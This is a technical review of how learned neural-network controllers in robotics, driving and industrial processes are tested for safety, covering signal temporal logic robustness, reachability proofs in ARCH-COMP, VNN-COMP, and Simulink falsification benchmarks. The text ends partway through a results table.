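# Benchmarks and simulators for testing the safety of learned controllers in manufacturing and autonomous driving

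## What is tested, and what a safety result can say

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car holding its distance from the one ahead, a chemical reactor, or a robot arm on an assembly line. Engineers have traditionally derived the controlling software from equations that describe the process. In an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, at least one component that affects control is trained on data instead. Often that component is the controller itself, usually a neural network. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the hoped-for benefit as better optimised and more flexible control.

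A neural network used as a controller is hard to inspect. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that neural networks can react wrongly to slight changes in their inputs, and that people mostly treat them as black boxes. Researchers have responded with a large but rather scattered set of methods, from mathematical proof to repeated runs in a simulator. These are broadly called safety verification, though usage varies. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use "verification" only for proving that a system meets its requirements and prefer "validation" for testing a full prototype in a simulated environment.

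### The control loop

The plant is the physical process being controlled, or a mathematical model of it. Sensors measure the plant's state. The controller uses that measurement and any outside input to compute a command. Actuators carry out the command, the plant moves to a new state, and the sensors measure that state.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) hung an industrial robot arm from the ceiling and had it pick and place objects while a person moved nearby. A camera system located 18 points on the person's body, and a second sensor, which combines radar with a camera, cross-checked the person's position. The controller ran 500 times a second, so a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers about 3 mm between commands. The plant here includes the person as well as the arm, because safety depends on the distance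 between them. Corso and colleagues make the same point about cars. A rule against hitting pedestrians concerns both the pedestrians and the car, so a test has to include both.

The controller in such a cell can be very simple. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows in proportion to the distance when someone is only in the outer zone, and stops when someone enters the inner zone. Parma and colleagues use a more complex controller that solves a small optimisation problem at every step, but people still specified all of the problem's terms.

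A learned controller takes the same place in the loop. Its designers train it by imitation, on examples of good control, or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The trained controller is often called a policy. Developers may also add a hand-written guard. In Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues' *X-Safe* (2026), the guard computes a safe region around the arm's current position and blocks every action of the policy that would leave it. Testing such a system evaluates the policy and guard together, so a good result applies to the combination.

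### Four things that papers run together

Papers on this subject often use one name for a simulator, a test problem, a requirement and a technique. The robot cell can illustrate how these four things differ.

The simulator is software that computes how the arm and the person move from one instant to the next. A benchmark instance defines the question to be answered by fixing the model of the arm, the controller, the starting positions, the movements open to the person, the requirement and the time limit. The specification is the requirement stated precisely enough for a computer to check. The verification method is the procedure applied to the instance, such as a proof tool, an automated search or a batch of random runs. One simulator can be used for hundreds of instances, and several methods can be applied to the same instance.

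Corso and colleagues formalize this by calling everything that can vary from outside, such as the path of the person's hand, a disturbance x. The simulator is a function f that turns a disturbance into a trajectory f(x), the full record of states over time. A failure is an x for which f(x) violates the specification. Finding one failure and estimating the total probability of all failures are separate tasks, and the second also requires a model of how likely each disturbance is.

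Changing only the specification can reverse a safety result. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates an older technical specification on robots that share space with people. One method the standard recognises is speed and separation monitoring, which requires the arm always to be far enough from the person to stop before contact. The required separation is the sum of the distance the person can cover while the arm reacts and brakes, the distance the arm covers in the same time, and allowances for sensor error and for reaching into the sensed zone.

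The inputs to that sum are a matter of judgement. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at up to 0.8 m/s, an arm at 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s. With allowances totalling 0.12 m, the required separation is 0.33 to 0.37 m, depending on how the arm brakes. Parma and colleagues assume a person at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m. For an arm at the same 0.3 m/s, the required separation is then 0.745 m. A run in which the closest approach is 0.5 m would therefore pass under the first set of assumptions and fail under the second.

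### Writing the requirement down and scoring a run

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) states the separation rule as S ≥ Sp at all times, where S is the measured separation and Sp the required one. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic formulas compare a signal with a threshold. "And", "or" and "not" combine these formulas, and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when they must hold, optionally within a window such as the next 100 seconds. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

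STL also yields a number, called robustness, for how well a run satisfies a formula. The run satisfies the formula if this number is positive and violates it if the number is negative. Robustness is calculated from the smallest parts of the formula up. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the robustness of "v is at least ε" is v − ε. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. For "always", as *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) shows, the robustness is the minimum over all time steps, and for "eventually" it is the maximum.

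Suppose a simulator records S − Sp at four instants and the values are 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 m. The robustness of "always at least the required separation" is the smallest value, −0.1 m, so the run fails by 10 cm despite the later recovery. The arm may not have touched anybody, because the shortfall is measured against the required separation, not zero distance. An average would be a poor measure of safety here, because it is 0.375 m and hides the violation. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* instead uses the total time for which the arm was too close, so a long shallow violation counts for more than a short deep one.

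The separation could also have dipped below the threshold between the first and second of the four samples, and the minimum would not show it. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes that samples can show whether a continuous-time requirement is met only under conditions on the sampling and the signal. A limit on how fast the signal changes is one such condition. If the margin cannot change faster than 2 m/s and the samples are 0.1 s apart, it can fall at most 0.1 m below the lower of two neighbouring samples, so a sampled minimum of 0.15 m would be enough to show that the margin stayed positive between samples.

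A rule that requires sufficient separation at all times is violated even when a person walks up to an arm that has already stopped. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) treats a fully stopped arm as safe, in line with the final draft of the revised ISO standard. The matching formula is "always, either the arm has stopped or the separation is sufficient", and the run above would pass it if the arm was at rest at the third sample. However, the robustness value then mixes speeds with distances, and Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the larger numbers can dominate it.

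An arm that never moves satisfies this formula. Safety requirements in general have this weakness, because they rule out bad events without requiring anything useful to happen. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, the standard industrial speed limiter that Parma and colleagues used as their baseline held the arm to 15% of its intended pace on average, and the arm completed 41 laps of its task. With one of the alternatives, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed badly from its path. A safety score alone would not show that difference, so a benchmark also needs to measure task performance.

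### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it senses next, as they do in the real cell. An open-loop test feeds the controller fixed inputs, such as recorded camera images, and scores its outputs, which do not affect later inputs. Tran and Xiang make a similar distinction for proofs. A proof about the network alone concerns its outputs for a given set of inputs, while a proof about the whole loop concerns the states of the plant, so it must include the physics.

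Tests on recorded frames and tests in closed loop can disagree in either direction. Suppose that in every recorded frame, a learned controller commands the arm to move towards the person 1 cm/s faster than the expert did. The error in each frame is tiny, but over ten seconds in closed loop it brings the arm 10 cm closer to the person than it ever was in the recording, into situations the recording doesn't cover. Feedback can also compensate for errors, so a controller that jitters around the right command may look worse on recorded frames than when it runs the arm.

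Open-loop tests remain in use because closing the loop takes a lot of work. A closed-loop test needs a model of everything the sensors would pick up after each action, and Tran and Xiang thought it unreasonable to expect a formal model of the surroundings, particularly for cameras. Open-loop tests avoid this by using recorded data, which come from the real world.

Many tests are partly closed-loop and partly open-loop. Parma and colleagues compared their controllers on the same pre-recorded human movements, which makes the comparison fair. The test was closed-loop for the arm, since each command changed its distance from the person at the next step, but open-loop for the person, who could not step back from an approaching arm or lean in to see what it was doing. Whether that matters depends on how much people react, which the recordings cannot show.

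### Proofs, counterexamples and clean runs

A proof covers every starting state and every allowed input in the stated set, including those nobody would think to simulate. The robot guard in *A General Safety Framework* shows how such a proof can work. At each step, the guard appends a complete stopping manoeuvre to the movement the learned agent proposes. It then checks the combined trajectory for contact between any link of the arm and any part of the human body in any time interval. If the check succeeds, the arm may proceed. If not, the arm executes the stopping manoeuvre that passed the check at the previous step. By induction, an arm that starts in a safe state stays safe indefinitely, whatever movements the agent proposes.

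These proofs hold only for the model. If the model caps the speed of a hand at 1.6 m/s and a stumbling worker's hand moves faster, the proof no longer applies. Some proofs are also limited in what they claim. Tran and Xiang explain that many proofs that compute an enclosure of all the states the system can enter cover only a finite period, and the guarantee in *X-Safe* is probabilistic. A failed proof attempt does not show that the system is unsafe, because an enclosure that is too large can overlap the unsafe region even when no actual trajectory enters it.

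A counterexample is a single input, such as a reach of the hand, that makes the robustness negative. It refutes the claim that the system always meets its specification, and anyone with the same benchmark instance can rerun it. It does not show how often such a reach occurs or whether the physical arm would fail in the same way.

Falsification is the automated search for such inputs. In the basic version that Song and colleagues describe, an optimiser tries one input after another, steers towards lower robustness, and stops at the first negative value or when its budget runs out. A search that runs out of budget is only weak evidence of safety, because a failure may lie in a region that the optimiser never visited. The number of attempts is not a direct measure of safety either, because the optimiser chose each input based on the last, so the inputs are not a random sample.

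When test runs are chosen at random, a record without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.00994, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after 300 such runs is about 1%, or 3 divided by 300. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

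A bound of one per cent is not very reassuring, because if each run represents a minute of work, it allows nearly five violations in an eight-hour shift. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same reasoning to driving. It puts the human rate of fatal accidents at no more than about one in 250 million kilometres, so showing by driving alone that an automated car does as well would take some 750 million kilometres without a death.

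The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the runs were drawn. If the simulated hand movements imitate trained staff on a normal day, the 1% does not apply to a visitor, or to the same staff when a part jams. The other assumption is that the samples are independent, which is easy to violate. Three hundred one-minute runs at 500 steps a second contain nine million control steps, but the steps within a run depend heavily on each other, so the n in the formula is still 300.

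Even separate runs can be near-copies. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, additional failure-free runs eventually reduce the assessor's confidence in the bound. This can happen because near-copies of one successful run would also produce a long failure-free streak. Tuning causes a related problem. Parma and colleagues sensibly chose their controller settings with an optimiser that penalised safety violations, but a 3/n bound for the tuned controller would require fresh runs drawn after tuning had finished.

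## Proofs on small models with neural network controllers

The usual way to prove a control loop safe is reachability analysis. A tool computes a set that contains every state the system can enter, then checks that set against the specification. One category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, tests such tools on loops with neural network controllers. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

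### Computing the enclosure

The plant in these benchmarks follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the command. Once per control period, for example every 0.1 s, the controller reads the state, computes u and holds it constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold.

The tool begins with the set of starting states, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. It then repeats three steps:

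1. It passes the current set through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a set that encloses every command the network could issue.
2. It solves the differential equation over one control period for all of these states and commands together. The solution encloses the states at the end of the period and at every moment within it, so a violation cannot hide between two samples as it can in a simulation.
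3. It compares the enclosure with the specification. If the system must avoid an obstacle, the enclosure may not touch it. If the system must reach a target, the enclosure has to lie entirely inside the target at some permitted time. The set at the end of the period then becomes the starting set for the next one.

The computed set of reachable states may be larger than the true one but never smaller, and the excess can grow quickly. For example, a plant with one variable, ẋ = u, might have the controller u = −x, a control period of 0.5 s and a starting x between 0.9 and 1.1. The state halves in each period, so after one period it lies between 0.45 and 0.55. A tool that stores only the ranges of x (0.9 to 1.1) and u (−1.1 to −0.9) computes a next state between 0.35 and 0.65. The upper bound is too high because it combines the state 1.1 with the command −0.9, which the controller issues only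 when x is 0.9. The computed range becomes 1.5 times as wide in every period, so after ten periods it is about 11.5 wide, while the true range is about 0.0002 wide.

The remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. If the tool encloses the command as −x plus or minus 0.01, the width of the range now halves in each period and then grows by 0.01, so it settles at 0.02.

The error term comes mostly from the network's nonlinear parts. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. If its input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the neuron is linear and adds no error. If the input could be anywhere between −1 and 1, a tool that uses linear bounds has to enclose a bent function between straight lines, and at an input of 0 the upper line allows an output of 0.5 where the true output is 0. A larger set of states leaves more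 neurons with inputs of uncertain sign, which widens the set of commands and enlarges the next set of states. As this repeats, the enclosure can grow until it is useless, even though every simulated run looks stable.

Splitting the starting box into smaller boxes and analysing each one separately helps, because fewer neurons are then uncertain. However, this can require many boxes. Cutting each of six variables into eight parts would give 262,144.

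The four tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in a few shared parameters and so preserve dependencies between variables. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network with linear functions and the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but passes ordinary zonotopes (centrally symmetric shapes with flat faces) through the network. immrax, from Georgia Tech, builds a larger system of equations, and a single trajectory of that system bounds the whole set.

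Each verdict is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run as a set computation, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors.

### The twelve benchmarks

Three benchmarks involve ground vehicles or mobile robots: the unicycle (a simple car model), the navigation task, and adaptive cruise control, which all four tools verified. The quadrotor is a fourth if flying robots count. VerticalCAS, the airplane and the docking problem involve other aircraft and spacecraft, and the rest are standard mechanical exercises. None of the twelve benchmarks represents a factory process. The closest is probably the double pendulum, which has a motor at each of its two joints, like a very simple robot arm.

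The table lists the other eleven. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues do not give the size of the network.

| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Specification | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight) | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of the three controllers | First controller: all states stay within ±2 for 20 s. Other two: reach a target within 5 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify all three; immrax verifies the two target cases |
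| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | Reach a target within 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks of 5 × 20 | Stay more than 100 ft apart vertically for ten one-second steps | Depends on the descent rate and the pilot model |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | Angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it; immrax falsifies its own version |
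| Double pendulum | 4 | – | Stay within a box for 1 s ("less robust" controller) or a tighter box for 0.4 s ("more robust") | First: CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it, CORA unknown. Second: all three falsify it |
| Airplane | 12 | – | Sideways position and three angles within ±1 for 2 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach falsify it |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | Avoid an unsafe box for 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it; immrax unclear |
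| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | Settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within a 5 s horizon | CORA and CROWN-Reach verify it; JuliaReach unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Keep below a speed limit that rises with distance, for 40 s | CORA and JuliaReach unknown |
| Navigation task | 4 | 2 × 64 | Avoid a box and be in the goal at 6 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach verify both controllers; immrax and JuliaReach verify the robust one |
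| CartPole (pole balanced on a cart) | 4 | – | Position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 s to 10 s | CORA verifies it for a smaller starting set; CROWN-Reach unknown |

The labels on the double pendulum's controllers are misleading. The controllers are tested against different specifications, so they cannot be ranked by the fact that the "more robust" one fails and the "less robust" one passes.

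### A robot that must get around a box

The navigation task is the benchmark closest to a mobile robot on a shop floor. The robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide around the point (3, 3). A square obstacle covers the area from 1 to 2 in both directions, and the goal is a square 1 wide around the origin. The straight line from start to goal runs through the obstacle from corner to corner, so the robot has to go around it. The network sets the turning rate and the acceleration every 0.2 s, or 30 times in the 6 s allowed.

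The benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained by standard reinforcement learning on individual states and the other trained on sets of states. Each set represents the uncertainty about a state, and updating the network's weights on the whole set should keep its output steady when the state changes slightly. The benchmark is meant to test whether training on sets makes a controller easier to verify.

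The robust controller is easier to verify than the standard one, though by how much depends on the tool. CORA needs 411.6 s for the standard controller and 2.3 s for the robust one, a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach needs 134.9 s and 22.5 s, a factor of six. It divides the starting square into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach verifies the robust controller in 7.6 s but cannot verify the standard one.

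Although JuliaReach failed on the standard controller, the other two tools proved that this controller also avoids the box and reaches the goal from every starting point in the square. The two controllers are equally safe by this specification, but they differ in how hard that is to prove. The benchmark includes only one controller of each kind, so it provides little evidence of how general this difference is.

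The proofs also cover only a robot that starts with a heading and speed of exactly zero, so they do not apply to one that starts slightly turned. The specification treats the robot as a point, and a proof for a real robot would need the obstacle enlarged to account for the robot's width.

### When the tool changes the problem

Some verdicts in the table apply to a modified benchmark. The largest change is in immrax, which cannot represent sample-and-hold and so assumes that the network updates its command continuously. This reverses the verdict on the single pendulum, whose angle must be at most 1 from 0.5 s onwards. The other three tools prove that the pendulum meets this requirement, but with continuous feedback, the angle is still above 1 at 0.5 s in a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set.

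Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern different systems. In the one-variable example above, x falls from 1.1 to 0.55 in 0.5 s if the controller holds its first command. If the controller keeps updating, it weakens the command as x falls, and x only reaches 1.1 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.67. A requirement that x be below 0.6 by then would pass in the first case and fail in the second. A digital controller samples its inputs, so the sample-and-hold verdict is more relevant to hardware.

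immrax's result on attitude control is unclear. The results table of Sasaki and colleagues marks it as falsified, while their text says that immrax verified it. They also name attitude control, along with the single pendulum, as a benchmark where continuous feedback can change the outcome. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had found disparities between immrax and the other tools on the same two benchmarks a year earlier. That slightly favours the table, but nobody should cite either verdict without checking the run archived in the competition's public repository.

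Other changes shrink the starting set. CORA verifies CartPole only after cutting the radius of the set to 40% in each of the four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach verifies the quadrotor only when the six uncertain variables start within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4, which leaves one part in 10¹² of the volume. CORA's results table lists CartPole as verified, with an asterisk, while JuliaReach's lists the quadrotor as unknown, which is the fair description.

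In VerticalCAS, one of nine networks advises a pilot every second to climb, descend or do neither. The pilot may respond with any acceleration from a short list, and the specification requires safety for every choice. Because some tools cannot follow all the choices efficiently, the organisers allow them to assume that the pilot always picks either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the first version and falsify the second. The original specification is therefore also false at this rate, since it permits the choices made in the second version. JuliaReach's results cover only the first version, so a reader who saw only those would wrongly conclude that the original specification holds.

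We can learn very little about the networks from the counterexamples at higher descent rates. If the aircraft starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 28.5 ft/s, the gap shrinks to 93 ft after two seconds even if the pilot immediately pulls up with the strongest acceleration on any of the lists, about 10.7 ft/s². No advice could therefore have satisfied the specification. At that point, the two aircraft are also still more than 20 seconds from overlapping horizontally. The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as one in which the aircraft are close both vertically and horizontally, but the formula that the tools check includes only the vertical condition.

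### The limits of the suite

Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that these problems are small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the airplane benchmark has the most inputs (12) and outputs (six). They note that tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, and suggest that the difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between network and plant. CartPole fits this explanation. Its controller acts every 0.02 s, so a proof over 10 s must cover 500 control periods, and any excess in the enclosure carries over from each period to the next.

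Spacecraft docking has remained unsolved for another year, although the plant is linear and the network is shallow. The organisers blame the specification, the only nonlinear one in the suite, which limits the speed to 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance. The small starting margin may also contribute. In the worst corner of the starting set, the distance is about 99, so the limit is 0.403, and the speed is already 0.396. The enclosure can therefore grow very little before it crosses the limit. JuliaReach can verify the benchmark when the starting velocities are halved, which lowers the worst starting speed to 0.198.

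The 2026 edition reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the four returning tools produced essentially the same verdicts. The progress was in speed, with a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries cutting its time on the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The number of tools fell from five to four because Vanderbilt University's NNV did not return.

There is no standard file format for the specifications, which the organisers keep in plain text. This is risky because the published descriptions contain mistakes. In VerticalCAS, the time to horizontal overlap is described as decreasing by one each second, but the equation below adds one. The climb advisories are given in feet per second, but 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound, so feet per minute must be meant. The attitude control benchmark requires the system to avoid an unsafe set, but its stated aim is to show that this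 specification does not hold. Three tools nevertheless report the specification as verified. Teams that implement these benchmarks from the text have to guess what was meant, and they could guess differently.

The competition does much better at making results repeatable. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the procedure. Developers submit their tool with a Dockerfile, a recipe from which a server builds a container, which is a sealed software environment with everything the tool depends on. The server runs every submission on the same type of machine, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory, and the organisers archive the code with the results. All four tools in the neural network category passed this check. No tool in ARCH-COMP's falsification category took part in it.

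A result is repeatable if the same code produces it again, but this does not establish whether the code is correct or how it would perform for a new user. Holzinger and Ladner point out that participants usually know every benchmark in advance and can tune their tools to it, while outside users tend to rely on default settings. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from 10⁻⁹ on the pendulums to 0.5 on the docking problem. The organisers have begun to use secret benchmarks to prevent such tuning, but only in the category for linear systems.

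### Checking the network without the plant

A second competition, VNN-COMP, tests tools on open-loop proofs, which cover the neural network alone. Each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The tool has to prove that every permitted input gives a permitted output, or find a permitted input that does not.

VNN-COMP is the larger event. It grew from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 11 teams and 30 benchmarks in 2026, with 3,618 instances in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances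 in the main track. CROWN-Reach extends this tool to closed loops.

VNN-COMP also has the standard format that ARCH-COMP lacks. Networks come in the common exchange format ONNX, and specifications come as VNN-LIB files. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if the tool shows that no input fits the description. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a replacement in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format.

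The best-known control benchmark in VNN-COMP is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of its 186 instances originally took days or never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 s per instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Such a proof establishes which advice the network gives in a region of encounters. Whether the aircraft then stay apart also depends on how they move and how the pilots react, which VerticalCAS is meant to include.

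Two other benchmarks include the plant by encoding it in the network. Each of the 12 cersyve instances combines a controller, a one-step model of the plant, and a safety certificate, which is another network that marks some states as safe. The verification tool has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and leads to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state then stays safe indefinitely, whereas no specification in ARCH-COMP's neural network category covers more than 40 s. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The method seems more powerful than step-by-step reachability, but it requires finding a certificate that works, and the plants here have only two to six state variables.

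The second of these benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a plane. Its instances involve a function V of the quadrotor's state that should decrease along every trajectory. The benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that the tools can handle the problem. A proof therefore applies to this approximation, and it extends to the original equations only with a separate bound on the difference between the two.

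LinearizeNN includes a camera, unlike the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The controller steers a taxiing aircraft from images, which a second network generates from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verification tool must prove that the steering command stays within a fixed band around a linear function of the inputs. This amounts to the first of the three steps of reachability analysis, and other software must do the other two. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, while real cameras also capture glare, dirt and parked vehicles.

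VNN-COMP gives some evidence of how far to trust the verification tools, because it scores their answers, awarding ten points for a right one and deducting 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. In the 2026 main track, they recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. There were none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. A false proof can still go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

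ARCH-COMP has no such penalties. The main evidence that its verdicts are correct is that no two tools in the 2026 neural network category contradicted each other on the same instance, excluding immrax, which solves modified problems.

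## Searching for failures in Simulink models of industrial systems

The proof tools in ARCH-COMP need the plant's equations and were tested on plants with at most 12 state variables. Falsification needs only a model that runs. Engineers often have one already, because many design controllers in Simulink, a MathWorks modelling environment in which they draw the plant and the controller as blocks connected by signals. In its basic form, the search feeds an input signal into the model and reads only the output, so the procedure is the same for a few equations as for a neural network.

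### The falsification loop

An optimiser works on numbers, so the tester first describes each input signal with a few numbers. For example, a 50-second throttle signal could consist of ten constant levels, each held for five seconds. Adding one constant value for the engine speed gives 11 numbers to choose. The search starts with random values, simulates the model with the resulting signals, and uses the robustness of each run to choose the next values, until it finds a violation or reaches its simulation limit.

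Suppose a fuel controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its reference. If the largest deviation in the first run is 12%, the robustness is 0.08. A second signal causes a deviation of 17%, which lowers the robustness to 0.03, so the optimiser tries similar signals. The third causes a deviation of 21%, so the robustness falls to −0.01 and the search ends.

Optimisers differ in how they choose the next inputs to test. Nelder–Mead keeps a small cluster of inputs and moves the worst one past the others. CMA-ES draws a batch from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best inputs. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse input, which lets it escape a local optimum. SOAR uses a statistical model of the robustness to decide where to restart its search.

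All of these algorithms involve chance, so researchers repeat the search and call each complete search a trial. The falsification rate is the share of trials that find a counterexample. A rate of 30 out of 30 means that the algorithm reliably finds a failure of the model, but that failure may require an input that hardly ever occurs in operation.

### Nine systems with conventional and learned controllers

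Song and colleagues built their benchmark because companies keep most industrial models private. They searched MathWorks' toolboxes and the research literature for Simulink models that were open-source, so that they could replace the controllers, and well documented, so that they could write suitable reward functions. The models also had to reflect industrial complexity, which is a matter of judgement. They chose nine systems from seven domains.

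| System | Task | Conventional controller | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | Model predictive | 297 |
| Lane keeping | Keep the car in the centre of its lane | Model predictive | 427 |
| Parking | Park the car on a target spot | Model predictive | 224 |
| Chemical reactor | Move an exothermic reactor to a new conversion rate | Model predictive | 316 |
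| Rocket landing | Land on a target position | Model predictive | 175 |
| Fuel control | Hold the air-to-fuel ratio at its reference | PI and feedforward | 281 |
| Wind turbine | Hold key components at their demanded values | PID and lookup table | 161 |
| Steam condenser | Hold the pressure at its reference | PID | 56 |
| Water tank | Hold the water level at its reference | PID | 919 |

A PID controller computes its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A PI controller uses only the first two. A model predictive controller predicts the plant's motion over a short horizon and optimises the command at every step.

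Song and colleagues trained replacements for these controllers with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG, TD3, PPO, A2C and SAC. They tried various settings and reward functions and kept the best results. The conventional controllers came with the models, and nobody selected the best of several designs, so the comparison somewhat favours the learned controllers.

The benchmark has five types of specification, and the fuel system illustrates four of them. Hard safety requires the relative deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio to stay at or below 0.2 for 30 seconds. Soft safety sets an ideal deviation of zero, mainly to measure the average and largest errors. Steady state requires the deviation to stay at or below 0.1 for 20 consecutive seconds. Resilience requires it to return to that range within one second whenever it leaves. The fifth type, liveness, requires something to happen eventually.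 For example, the parking controller must at some point make the car move.

Song and colleagues first ran each system on 100 random input signals, with the conventional and the learned controllers. They then searched for violations of hard safety with four algorithms: Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES from the tool Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR from the tool S-TaLiRo. They ran each algorithm for 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial.

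### The effect of the controller and the algorithm

The table shows in how many of the 30 trials each algorithm found a violation, for five of the nine systems.

| System and controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser, conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steam condenser, DDPG, PPO and A2C (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
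| Chemical reactor, DDPG, PPO and TD3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, DDPG and TD3 (each) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, conventional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
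| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

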